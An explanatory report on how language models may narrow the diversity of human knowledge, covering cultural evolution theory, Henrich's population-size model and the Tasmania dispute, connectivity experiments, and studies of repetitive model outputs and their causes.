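# AI-mediated cultural transmission and the diversity of human knowledge

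## The question and the ideas it rests on

AI-mediated cultural transmission is the passing of knowledge, skills and habits between people through an AI system. People have long passed on knowledge through teachers, books and search engines. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, language models (programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece) have taken over part of this role, and a few models now serve a very large number of people. Researchers disagree about how this affects the variety of things people know and try.

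A small example from computer programming shows the feedback loop. A program that uses chance needs a "seed", a number that starts its random number generator, and one seed is generally as good as another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) documents that programmers converged quickly on the seed 42 after ChatGPT's release. Programmers already had a habit of using 42, and the pattern is consistent with AI assistants having strengthened it. Many people ask an assistant for similar code, get code containing 42, and publish their versions. AI companies then gather public code to train the next model. Because 42 appears more often in that model's training data than in its predecessor's, the new model may well produce it more often.

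Nobody is worse off for sharing a seed, but some questions, such as when to sow beans in a dry district, have better and worse answers. If every gardener sows in the week that the same model recommends, nobody finds out whether another week would have given a bigger crop. The question is whether learning and writing through a few models, which companies then retrain partly on the results, uses up the variation that the growth of knowledge depends on.

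### Variation, transmission and selection

Human culture is cumulative, meaning that knowledge and skill build up over generations beyond what one person could invent alone. The !Kung San of the Kalahari need to know which plants are edible, where to find water and how to make arrow poison, and no single person worked all of that out. *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018) reduces the process to four conditions. Someone changes a behaviour, others learn the change, the change improves performance, and the cycle repeats so that improvements accumulate.

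Meerkat pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, but later meerkats don't improve on the habit. Homing pigeons come closer to accumulating improvements. In an experiment that Mesoudi and Thornton describe, one pigeon learned a route home and then flew it with an inexperienced partner. The experimenters then replaced the more experienced bird with a novice, repeating this over five "generations". The last pairs in these chains flew shorter routes than birds that flew alone or in unchanging pairs.

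Cultural evolution, the field that studies such processes, divides them into variation, transmission and selection. Variation means that differences arise, as when one gardener sows early and another late. Transmission means that people pass these differences on by example, teaching or writing. Selection means that people keep some variants and drop others. Transmission and selection both depend on variation. Mesoudi and Thornton point out that without it culture does not change, and in Joseph Henrich's well-known model all improvement comes from lucky guesses and copying errors.

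An individual learner finds something out directly, at a cost in time and failed attempts, while a social learner copies it from others. Social learners have several strategies:

- Conformist copying is copying what is common more often than its frequency alone would give. If 60 per cent of gardeners sow in April, a conformist newcomer does so with a probability above 60 per cent.
- Payoff-biased copying is copying whoever, or whatever, does best.
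- Critical social learning is copying, checking the copy against the world, and finding out for oneself if it fails.

### Where machines enter

*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard account of AI's place in this scheme. It argues that intelligent machines now act on variation, transmission and selection at once. The paper illustrates a change in each with an example from European history. Chinese gunpowder added a new variant to warfare, the printing press changed transmission, and the Renaissance taste for Classical ideals changed selection. The paper offers tentative conjectures about the effects of machines, including both gains and losses in diversity.

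| Part | Where machines enter | Possible gain | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | Systems produce new game strategies, images and designs | Solutions that people would not have reached | Machines crowd people out of creative work |
| Transmission | Chatbots pass on what people have written | Easier retrieval and better preservation of documented knowledge | Stronger biases, and erosion of languages with little training text |
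| Selection | Feeds and rankings choose what people see, and people choose among models | Feeds that designers set up to favour diversity | More attention for what is already popular |

The row on variation covers two different kinds of machine. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, improved by playing against itself, and in one game it played a move after estimating a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. Brinkmann and colleagues contrast this with language models, which they say primarily learn to reproduce what people have already produced. That was a fair description in 2023. How far it still holds matters a good deal to this report's question, because a machine that tests its ideas can add variants as well as pass them on.

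Machines can also distort the cues that social learners go by. Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026) observe in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* that conformist copying responds to how common something appears to be. A feed that repeatedly shows a marginal view can therefore make it look like the majority's. Brinkmann and colleagues describe the opposite danger, that if companies tailor models to each user's worldview, people may no longer share a picture of the world, a "Tower of Babel".

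### How a language model learns and answers

Companies build a language model in two stages. During pretraining, the model predicts the next word (strictly, the next "token", which may be part of a word) across an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's predictions are nearly random at first. Training gradually adjusts its weights, the large set of numbers that make up the model, until likely words such as "right" get high probabilities. Post-training then turns this predictor into an assistant, as Anthropic (2026) describes for its Claude models. In one common method, people compare alternative answers and training favours the kind they prefer, which is a form of selection.

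To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next word, and the software draws one word at random according to those probabilities. The process then repeats with that word added. If the probabilities are 75 per cent for "right", 20 per cent for "around" and 5 per cent for "back", plain sampling gives "back" once in twenty tries. Because the words are drawn at random, the same question can get different answers.

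Two common settings change these probabilities. "Temperature" sharpens or flattens the distribution by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they add up to one. At T = 0.5, "right" rises from 75 to 93 per cent and "back" falls below half a per cent. "Top-p" sampling keeps only the most likely words, just enough for their combined probability to reach a threshold. With a threshold of 90 per cent, "right" and "around" are enough, so "back" never appears. Rare continuations can therefore disappear when the model answers, even if it has learned them.

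OpenAI trains each new generation of models from scratch on a new dataset rather than retraining the previous one, so mostly text passes from one generation to the next. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a dataset of more than 10 trillion tokens, including text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and material that OpenAI's own crawler collected between about March 2013 and May 2026. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, also lists Common Crawl, along with a crawl that ran from March 2024 to July 2026.

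Some of the model-written text in these datasets is synthetic data that the companies make on purpose. OpenAI, for example, used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to produce training material for GPT-6 Astra. Other model-written text comes from web pages where people have posted a chatbot's answer or their own version of it. Both companies filter what they collect, and Anthropic mentions removing duplicates, though that would probably miss copies of the same advice that are worded differently. Neither summary gives the share of crawled text that came from a model, a figure that would help to show how much model output returns as training data.

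### Novelty and diversity

Youngblood and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement about AI and culture comes from confusing novelty with diversity. Novelty is how far a single item departs from what came before it. Diversity is how much the items in a set differ from one another, so a single item can't have it.

The bean example shows how the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose the local custom is to sow in week 0, and four gardeners experiment by sowing two weeks early, one week early, one week late and two weeks late. Their average distance from custom is 1.5 weeks, and the average gap between two gardeners is 2.33 weeks. The next year all four ask the same model, which favours late sowing, and they sow three, three, four and four weeks late. Every gardener is now further from custom than any of them was before, but the average gap between two gardeners has shrunk to 0.67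 weeks and nobody sows early.

Youngblood and colleagues report a similar result from a brainstorming experiment in which participants had to invent a toy from a brick and a fan. Without AI, every idea was unique. With ChatGPT, 94 per cent of ideas shared overlapping concepts, and nine participants independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Each of the nine may well have thought the name original. In a separate study, each participant's ideas were about as varied with ChatGPT as with another tool, but different participants' ideas were more alike with ChatGPT. Youngblood and colleagues attribute this to many people sampling from the same distribution.

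However, a fall in diversity does not prove harm, because successful cultural evolution also reduces diversity as people drop what fails and refine what works. If late sowing is best, the four gardeners have lost nothing by agreeing on it. The problem is that they agreed before anyone had compared the harvests.

### Two measures of diversity

One common measure of diversity in a set of texts is average pairwise similarity. A program turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then scores every pair of texts, usually by the cosine of the angle between their lists. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means the texts are unrelated. The measure is the average score over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs in a set of n texts, and a higher average means less diversity.

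It is easy to read too much into these scores. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked models for a metaphor involving time. Two answers about an ever-flowing river scored 0.864, but another pair about rivers scored only 0.689 because one mentioned a river without bridges and the other fallen leaves. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas still scored above 0.8, the threshold Jiang and colleagues had used for convergence. Answers to the same question share vocabulary and form whatever they assert. Some excess similarity remained after correcting for this, but a raw score means little without such a comparison.

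The other measure counts types. Ecologists developed it for species, and it works equally well for metaphors, claims or bean varieties. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of each type, the effective number of types is the exponential of the Shannon entropy:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The exponential of the entropy gives the effective number of types, which is the number of equally common types that would have the same entropy. *Entropy and diversity* (Jost, 2006) explains why the exponential matters. A forest with sixteen equally common species is, in the ordinary sense, twice as diverse as one with eight. Their effective numbers are 16 and 8, but their entropies in base 2 are 4 and 3, which suggests a much smaller difference.

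Suppose a village grows four varieties of bean, each in a quarter of the gardens. The entropy is ln 4, or 1.39, and D is exactly 4. If a model's advice then spreads and leads to one variety being grown in 85 per cent of the gardens and each of the others in 5 per cent, the entropy falls to −(0.85 ln 0.85 + 3 × 0.05 ln 0.05), about 0.59, and D falls to about 1.8. The village is less than half as diverse by this measure, although it still grows all four varieties.

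Real answers from language models can closely resemble the narrowed village. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, and 80.5 per cent of the answers used a river. The effective number of comparisons was 6.23, but answers that offered several metaphors raised it considerably. Among the 617 that committed to one, it was 1.86.

The effective number also has a weakness, because someone must first decide what counts as a type. River, stream and brook could be three types or one. Pairwise similarity avoids that decision but doesn't separate differences in ideas from differences in wording, so it is safer to use both measures.

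### The links in the argument

Critics most fear knowledge collapse, a lasting shrinkage of the knowledge a society holds and uses. The argument that a chatbot's tendency to choose rivers could lead to such a collapse has five steps, and all of them must hold. If five independent claims are each 80 per cent likely, the chance that all five are true is only about a third. The steps in this argument are surely not independent, so that figure is not an estimate of its probability, but strong evidence for one step does not establish the others.

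1. Models answer narrowly. The river metaphors support this, at least for one kind of request. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, applied the effective number to factual claims from 27 models on 155 topics. Diversity had risen substantially over three years, though every model still fell short of a modest web-search baseline.

2. People adopt the answers. They may edit them, reject them or take only the surface. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* programs grew more alike in syntax, with no comparable narrowing in the ideas behind them.

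3. Repetition and retraining compound the loss. A single round of narrowing might be tolerable. The fear is of a loss that grows with each round, as in model collapse, where a lineage of models trained on its own output loses accuracy and diversity, rare content first. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) extends the concern to several models that learn from their pooled output.

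4. People stop finding things out. A gardener who reads the model's advice and then tries another week anyway puts variation back. The worry needs such people to become too few, because copying is cheaper than experiment.

5. Nothing else resupplies variation. This may be the hardest step to establish, since the evidence already includes exceptions. In one experiment that *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) reviews, exposure to AI-generated ideas made people's ideas more different from one another. In another, with 879 participants, networks of people and AI together sustained the highest diversity, while diversity declined over time in networks of AI alone. AI systems that search for new solutions and test them are another possible source.

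## Why the growth of knowledge depends on variation

Many crafts have improved over centuries, even though copying usually loses something. A gardener who learns to grow beans by watching the best grower in the district will miss some details, misremember others, and probably harvest less. If every generation learned this way, we would expect skill to decline. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, explains the improvement with a short model in which it depends on how many people copy and how much their results differ.

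### Henrich's model

Take kilos of beans from a standard plot as the measure of skill, and suppose that the best gardener harvests 40. In the next generation, N learners all try to copy that gardener, with varying success. Henrich draws each learner's result from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. Two numbers describe it:

- α is how far the most common result falls short of the original. If α is 7, the most common harvest is 33 kilos.
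- β is the spread. The larger it is, the more the learners' results differ.

The long upper tail pulls the average above the most common result, by 0.577β. With β = 1, the average learner harvests 33.58 kilos.

A few learners do far better than that, through luck, a useful mistake or an experiment that worked, and the next generation copies the best of them. So the thing to work out is the best of N results. If m is the most common result, the probability that one learner ends up below some value x is

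exp(−e^(−(x − m)/β))

The probability that all N learners end up below x is this expression raised to the power N. This multiplies the inner exponential by N, which is the same as increasing m by β ln N. The best result therefore follows the same curve shifted up by β ln N, so the best learner's expected result is higher than the average learner's by that amount.

Starting from the old best, subtract α and add 0.577β to get the average learner, then add β ln N to get the new best. The expected change per generation is

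Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Average skill changes by the same amount, because it stays β ln N below the best as long as N is constant.

With α = 7, β = 1 and 1,000 learners, ln N is 6.91 and skill grows by about 0.49 kilos per generation. With 100 learners, ln N is 4.61 and skill falls by about 1.8 kilos. Skill grows only when N is above exp(α/β − 0.577), which is about 616 learners here. Group size matters because a single learner has roughly a 1 in 1,100 chance of beating the gardener they copied. The chance that at least one learner does so is about 60 per cent among 1,000 learners and 9 per cent among 100.

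The number of learners enters only through its logarithm, so extra people bring diminishing returns. Ten times as many learners add 2.3 kilos per generation when β = 1. The spread has a much stronger effect, as these figures for α = 7 show:

| Spread | Change with 100 learners | Change with 1,000 learners | Learners needed for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | −4.4 | −3.3 | about 675,000 |
| β = 1 | −1.8 | +0.5 | about 616 |
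| β = 2 | +3.4 | +8.0 | about 19 |

Halving the variation among copies raises the number of learners needed about a thousandfold. This is the theory's clearest argument for valuing variation. Most of the variation consists of bad copies, but these do no lasting harm because nobody in the next generation learns from them.

α and β differ from skill to skill. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to people who learn with AI and gives some examples. Creative writing is hard to copy and its results vary widely, so α and β are both high. Both are low for business writing. Advanced mathematics is hard to learn and beginners tend to make the same errors, so α is high and β is low, which is the worst combination for growth.

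The model relies on some strong assumptions. One is that learners succeed or fail independently of each other. If a thousand gardeners all make the same guess, the district gets only one try. Another is that learners can tell who is best. Henrich relaxes this by letting people copy the best person only a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise. The change in average skill is then multiplied by p, so growth or decline is slower, but the number of learners needed for growth stays the same. This version assumes that no skill is lost, on average, when people copy their parents. If some were lost, more learners would be needed.

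The model also assumes that the world doesn't change. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) distinguishes this kind of loss, where the copy is a worse version of something still true, from the loss when a perfect copy goes out of date.

### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain an archaeological puzzle. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Some of the difference seems to have come from loss. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, the ratio of stone tools to bone tools rose from 3 to 1 about 7,000 years ago to 15 to 1 about 4,000 years ago, and bone tools then vanished from the record. Stone tools, meanwhile, became somewhat finer.

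About 4,000 people lived on the island at European contact. Henrich estimates that 800 to 1,000 of them were learners of a typical skill, leaving out children and older people and assuming that men and women learned different skills. The islanders had lost contact with the much larger population to the north.

The model can explain why some skills declined while others improved. Suppose that β is 1 and the number of learners drops from 4,000 to 1,000. A skill with α = 7 still grows, but by 0.5 per generation instead of 1.9. A harder skill with α = 8, which had been growing by 0.9 per generation, starts shrinking by 0.5. In Henrich's account, the decline stops when people settle on simpler tools that they can copy more reliably.

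Some archaeologists have argued instead that Tasmanians gave up tools that were no longer worth the effort in their climate. Henrich points out that the people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived further south in a similar maritime climate and hunted similar animals, had bows, barbed spears, nets and sewn bark canoes. They had also stayed in contact with the mainland. Another possibility is that small populations lose tools by chance, as when the few people who know a technique die without teaching it. Henrich objects that people would eventually have reinvented such useful tools. In his model, reinvention doesn't help much, because a group with too few learners loses the skill again.

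Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and its application to Tasmania. Their archaeological objection is that a shortage of learners should have eliminated the harder skills first. Bone points are the only artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and they were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Later Tasmanians still wove baskets and built seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make.

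They also dispute the assumption that people copy the most skilled. In simulations, the link between population size and skill disappears if people copy only their parents or only the majority. If people copy at random, the link holds only within a certain range of population sizes. Finally, they count eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation for the complexity of a society's culture. Only two found the predicted link, while four found that complexity was correlated only with environmental risk, which gives people a reason to have more specialised tools.

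Henrich, Boyd and colleagues point out in their reply, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, that people rarely rely on one way of learning. Children usually learn from their parents first, then switch to someone better if they find one. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, report learning most skills from a parent, but young men learn elephant hunting from great hunters. As long as some people switch, p is above zero and population size matters.

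On the eight studies, they argue that a census is the wrong measure of N, the number of people who share information, because a small band that often meets its neighbours can draw on a large pool. They add that several of the negative studies use the same or very similar data, and that one contains no empirical test. They left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper, saying that "little hinges on this single example".

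The point about N is sound, and Henrich made it in 2004. It also makes the theory hard to refute with archaeological data, because unrecorded contact could explain almost any mismatch. Tasmania is probably weak evidence for or against the theory.

Henrich and colleagues cite better field evidence from Tonga, where Bell studied women learning a weaving technique. Their skills did follow a Gumbel distribution. Bell also estimated α and β and found that skill could plausibly decline if the teachers weren't good enough. The technique had died out after European contact, and weavers had to start reconstructing it from a tattered museum specimen. The study covers only one craft, but it at least measures the quantities in the model.

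### Group size in the laboratory

Experimenters can set the number of people who share information, whereas archaeologists can only guess at it. In a 2013 experiment led by Maxime Derex, groups of different sizes saw demonstrations of how to make two virtual tools, a simple one that earned little and a complex one that earned more. Small groups were much more likely to fall back on the simple tool and lose the complex one for good. Michael Muthukrishna and others also found that smaller groups lost skills. According to Henrich and colleagues, larger groups generally ended up with better techniques across experiments with tasks such as tying knots, solving jigsaw puzzles and building virtual totem poles.

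Participants in these experiments could see how well others had done and choose whom to copy. They did not always copy the best person, and group size still mattered. These results answer part of the criticism from Vaesen and colleagues, although Derex and Muthukrishna also co-wrote the reply that summarises the experiments.

A 2010 experiment by Caldwell and Millen, however, found no link between group size and skill, which Henrich and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of the task. Extra people may also be of little use to learners who can't tell whom to copy. Martens, a critic of another experiment, suggested that this problem had held back its larger populations and that a cue such as prestige would have helped them. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, who ran that experiment, call the idea plausible in *Reply to Martens* (2019) but say that they did not test it.

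### Separate lines of work

In Henrich's model, everyone copies the same person, so any rival method disappears within a generation. Skill can still grow indefinitely without a diversity of methods, because each round of copying produces a new spread of results. This works because the model has a single scale of skill with no dead ends.

Inventions often combine things that developed separately. *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) gives the example of a bench vise, which combines a screw with a lever. If everyone had worked only on improving screws, there would have been no lever to combine them with.

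Derex and Boyd tested the idea with a computer game in which players mixed a remedy for a virus. They started with six ingredients and used three at a time, which allowed 56 mixtures. Two of these unlocked a new ingredient, A1 or B1. Each opened a separate path, from A1 to A2 and A3 or from B1 to B2 and B3, and scores rose along the way. A player needed both A3 and B3 to get beyond the third step.

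Players worked in groups of six and had 72 trials each. In fully connected groups, everyone saw the other five players' remedies after every trial. In partly connected groups, players were split into three pairs and saw only their partner's remedies, but from the middle of the game someone occasionally moved to another pair. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, there were 144 participants, which makes 24 groups.

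| Result | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Found A3 | 50% | 91.7% |
| Found B3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Found both | 0% | 58.3% |

These percentages come from twelve groups of each kind. Seven partly connected groups found both ingredients, and all seven combined them. No fully connected group found both. The sample is small, but a gap that wide would arise by chance only about once in 200 times.

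The fully connected groups failed because their members copied success so quickly. In almost 70 per cent of cases, players took up a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery. These groups were ahead early on, but on average they reached their best remedy after 35 trials and found nothing better in the second half of the game. By then, moving to the other path would have meant accepting lower scores for a while.

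Five of the partly connected groups still failed. In three of them, all three pairs happened to take the same path, so they had nothing new to offer one another. In the other two, pairs on different paths met too early in their progress, and everyone switched to whichever path was ahead.

An earlier experiment by Mason and Watts, which Derex and Boyd discuss, had the opposite result. Its players searched a two-dimensional map for the most rewarding position, and better-connected groups did better even though the map had many peaks. The results probably differ because the tasks differ. A player stuck on a low peak could jump anywhere on the map in one move, while players in the remedy game had to find B1 and B2 before they could reach B3. Separate lines of work are most valuable when a solution takes several steps to build and combines parts from different lines.

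### How much separation helps

Players could easily copy a remedy in the game, but real skills are harder to copy, so splitting people up has a drawback that the experiment couldn't show. The bean growers with α = 7 and β = 1 need about 616 learners for their skill to grow. A district of 1,000 learners improves, but if it splits into two halves of 500 that never meet, skill falls in both. Agreeing on one method helps here because every learner then works on the best method so far.

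In *Divide and conquer*, Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) simulated 600 people to look for the best balance. Inventions in their model form a branching tree, in which each item can lead to two more complex ones. At each step, a person has a 0.5 per cent chance of inventing the next item on a branch. People then copy others in their own subgroup, making more errors with more complex items. They also have a 1 per cent chance of visiting another subgroup.

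In the model, a person must also know C^r different items before they can improve on an item at complexity level C. The exponent r sets how much invention depends on diversity. At r = 1, a single branch supplies enough items, but at higher values people need items from several branches. The simulations compared populations split into 1, 5, 10 and 60 equal subgroups.

| Dependence on diversity | Items needed to improve on a level-5 item | Best number of subgroups |
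|---|---|---|
| None (r = 1) | 5 | 1 |
| Weak (r = 1.3) | 8 | 5 |
| Strong (r = 1.6) | 13 | 10 |

Sixty subgroups of ten people were too many in every case. They didn't produce the greatest diversity, because they kept losing complex items and there are only a few simple ones. Contact also had to stay rare. With ten subgroups and r = 1.6, raising the chance of a visit from 1 to 10 per cent made the subgroups more alike and their inventions less complex.

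These numbers don't show how many groups a real society should have. The model assumes that complex inventions need diverse knowledge, and nobody knows the value of r for medicine or bean growing. Derex and colleagues cite independent support for this assumption from an analysis of 17.9 million academic papers. Papers that built on unusual combinations of earlier work were more likely to have a high impact. This is a correlation, though, and bolder researchers may both draw on a wider range of sources and do better research.

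Groups can remain separate without being physically far apart. Derex and colleagues note that the internet gives academics access to work from everywhere, but physicists and biologists still explore different problems because they specialise. People can therefore share a source of information and still pursue separate lines of work, provided that they ask different questions of it and don't all adopt the same answer.

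How much diversity people need, and of what kind, depends on the task. For a routine task that is easy to copy, such as writing a standard business letter, people lose little by all using the same method. A difficult craft needs many people making varied attempts at it, even if they all start from the same method. Inventions that combine several lines of work also need some people to keep developing methods that currently look second best. In all three cases, variation helps only if people have a way to recognise and spread what works.

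Records of the board game Go provide some evidence from outside the laboratory that variety is greatest at a middle level of connection. Youngblood and colleagues describe an analysis of four centuries of games, in which the diversity of opening moves was highest when the population of players was neither very small nor very large. Diversity peaked in the early 1980s and then fell as many small groups of players gave way to a few large ones. The fall began before any program could beat the best human players, so closer connection among people can reduce diversity without AI.

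## Why language models give similar answers

Closer contact between people can make their behavior more alike, as it did among Go players. People who ask the same chatbot are connected in a similar way, even if they never meet. This reduces variety only if the chatbot gives them similar answers, and it matters less if people use different chatbots that give different answers. The two things to measure are therefore how often one model repeats its answers and how similar the answers of different models are.

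### Repetition within one model

Someone who asks a chatbot which car to buy sees one answer and can't tell whether the next person got the same one. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) put 1,100 questions with many good answers to 20 models, ten times each, and counted the different answers. Two answers counted as different if a person who had read one would probably benefit from reading the other, so a story retold with new names did not count as a different answer. A small classifier made these judgements and agreed with people 79 per cent of the time.

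Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 different answers out of ten, and GPT-4o averaged 2.88. When asked for the best car of 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five answers shown in the paper. Eight of the researchers, asked the same question, named eight different cars. One person asked ten times would probably repeat the same car too, but a chatbot with millions of users replaces many advisers.

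The tiny Llama-3.2-1B was the most varied model, with 6.74 different answers. It scored below GPT-4o on a measure that combined variety with quality, so some of its variety came from bad answers. Another small model, Gemma 2 2B, beat GPT-4o on both measures.

Language models repeat plots as well as words across the stories they write. *Echoes in AI* (2025) reports that 16 out of 100 generated texts used a bakery as a landmark, a detail that seems inventive until a reader has seen it in several stories. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes three stories that a model wrote from the opening "Without a goodbye". In all three, a woman called Elara vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold.

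*Artificial Hivemind* measured repetition on a larger scale, collecting 50 answers to each of 100 questions from each of 25 models. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.805 across 15 newer models. These raw scores overstate the repetition, because answers to the same question typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when their ideas differ.

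Neither study compared the models with people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors online, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Without a human comparison, it is hard to say whether the models overuse the river metaphor or just reflect a habit that goes back to Heraclitus.

### Learning what is probable

Pretraining passes on any imbalance in the text to the language model, but it discourages the model from exaggerating that imbalance. Suppose 70 per cent of writers compare time to a river and 30 per cent to a thief. In pretraining, the penalty for each word is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A model that predicts 70 and 30 per cent has an average penalty of 0.61, while one that predicts 90 and 10 per cent has an average of 0.76. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) are therefore only partly right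 when they argue, in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, that models give similar answers partly because predicting the next word in pretraining favours probable continuations and smooths over unusual ones.

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested whether a model favours certain answers before a company turns it into an assistant. They took the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had only been pretrained, and trained it on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors dealt with the five test topics or used the comparisons that models usually choose for them. As soon as the model learned the format, it favoured a particular comparison for four of the five topics.

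The researchers then added one metaphor for each topic. When they added the one the model already used most, it appeared in 48 to 92 per cent of the answers, depending on the topic. When they added a comparison of time to a sandwich, the model did not use it and still compared time to a river in 48 per cent of the answers. The model needed five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor to learn it. The model's usual metaphors seem to come from pretraining, but how often a comparison appeared in the pretraining text did not predict them on its own, so part of the cause is still unexplained.

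### Sampling settings

After a model computes its probabilities, the sampling settings can narrow them further. Suppose a model assigns the probabilities in the first column below to five comparisons for time.

| Comparison | Model's probabilities | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.5, then top-p 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 50% | 76.9% | 80.0% |
| Thief | 20% | 12.3% | 12.8% |
| Weaver | 15% | 6.9% | 7.2% |
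| Fire | 10% | 3.1% | 0 |
| Train | 5% | 0.8% | 0 |
| Effective number | 3.79 | 2.20 | 1.88 |

A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and divides it by the total of the squares, 0.325. River becomes 0.25/0.325, or 76.9 per cent. The top-p setting then keeps the most likely options until their combined probability reaches 90 per cent. River and thief reach only 89.2 per cent, so it also keeps weaver and removes fire and train. The entropy of the remaining three options is 0.631, and exp(0.631) is 1.88. Users can now see only three of the five comparisons, and four users out of five get a river.

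Low temperatures and cut-offs are common defaults, but they can't be the main cause of the repetition. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues found so few different answers at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. *Artificial Hivemind* also tested a temperature of 2 with another kind of cut-off, called min-p, and 61.2 per cent of pairs still scored above 0.8. This second result is weaker evidence, because a reanalysis cited by Schaeffer and colleagues found no gain in diversity from min-p in ratings that its inventors had collected.

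### What tuning adds

Researchers most often blame post-training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues explain how people's taste for familiar text could cause the narrowing. When people compare two answers, they tend to prefer the one that is easier to process, even if both are equally good. Let p(y) be the base model's probability of giving answer y. The reward that the raters' choices imply is then

reward(y) = quality(y) + α ln p(y)

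where α is the strength of the taste for typical text. Preference training raises the reward, but a second number, β, sets a penalty for moving away from the base model. The best trade-off gives each answer a new probability proportional to

p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality(y)/β)

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and only the power matters. A low temperature also raises probabilities to a power. If α equals β, the power is 2, and the effective number for the five comparisons falls from 3.79 to 2.20, as it did at a temperature of 0.5. But here the change is in the model itself, so setting the temperature to 1 doesn't reverse it.

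To check that α is above zero, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had scored as equally correct. The raters found the more typical answers more helpful, and the researchers estimated α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model they used to measure typicality. These estimates are good evidence of a bias, but they depend on one rating scale and on average probabilities per token, and they don't measure how much any particular company's training sharpens a model.

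Most of the loss in their own test happened before preference training, during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. They measured the diversity of poems, as one minus the average similarity, at each stage of training Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model. Diversity fell from 45.4 per cent in the base model to 20.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, and then to 10.8 per cent after preference training. Fortier and colleagues also found that answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning.

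Tuning often makes a model's output less diverse, but not always, and the effect varies with the training recipe. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared versions of a model trained in different ways. The "Think" version lost most of its diversity in supervised fine-tuning, and the "Instruct" version lost most of its diversity in preference training. Another version skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. It kept at least 71 per cent of the base model's diversity on every task, with a median of 94 per cent. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found cases in which fine-tuned models were more varied than their target.

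A narrower range of answers can be useful. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* gives the example of models that write efficient code more often. To judge the loss, we need to know which ideas disappear. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked base and tuned versions of eight open model families how to deal with climate change. They worded the question 64 ways, asked each version 50 times, and sorted the ideas in the answers into 48 topics.

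The tuned models mentioned renewable energy much more often than the base models did, and mentioned nuclear energy, social and political approaches and alternative economic systems less often. The odds that a large tuned model would mention renewables were about 45 times those for a small base model. The paper describes this as "45 times more likely", but a ratio of odds can be much larger than the ratio of probabilities. If renewables came up in 10 per cent of the base model's answers, for example, they would come up in about 83 per cent of the tuned model's. The questions asked for a "best" or "most promising" solution, which invites a single answer, but the base models gave a wider range of answers to the same questions.

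### Similarity between models

Models from different companies often give similar answers, so switching between them gives people less variety than if each model had its own favourites. *Artificial Hivemind* reports that the average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, scored 0.81. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

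The models did differ, though. *Artificial Hivemind* took the 50 most similar answers to each question and found that they came from about 8 of the 25 models on average. If every model had its own distinct answers, the number would be 1. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the models were interchangeable. They also examined 43 of the original study's models and found a river in 90.2 per cent of their metaphors about time. Time was an extreme case, one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tested.

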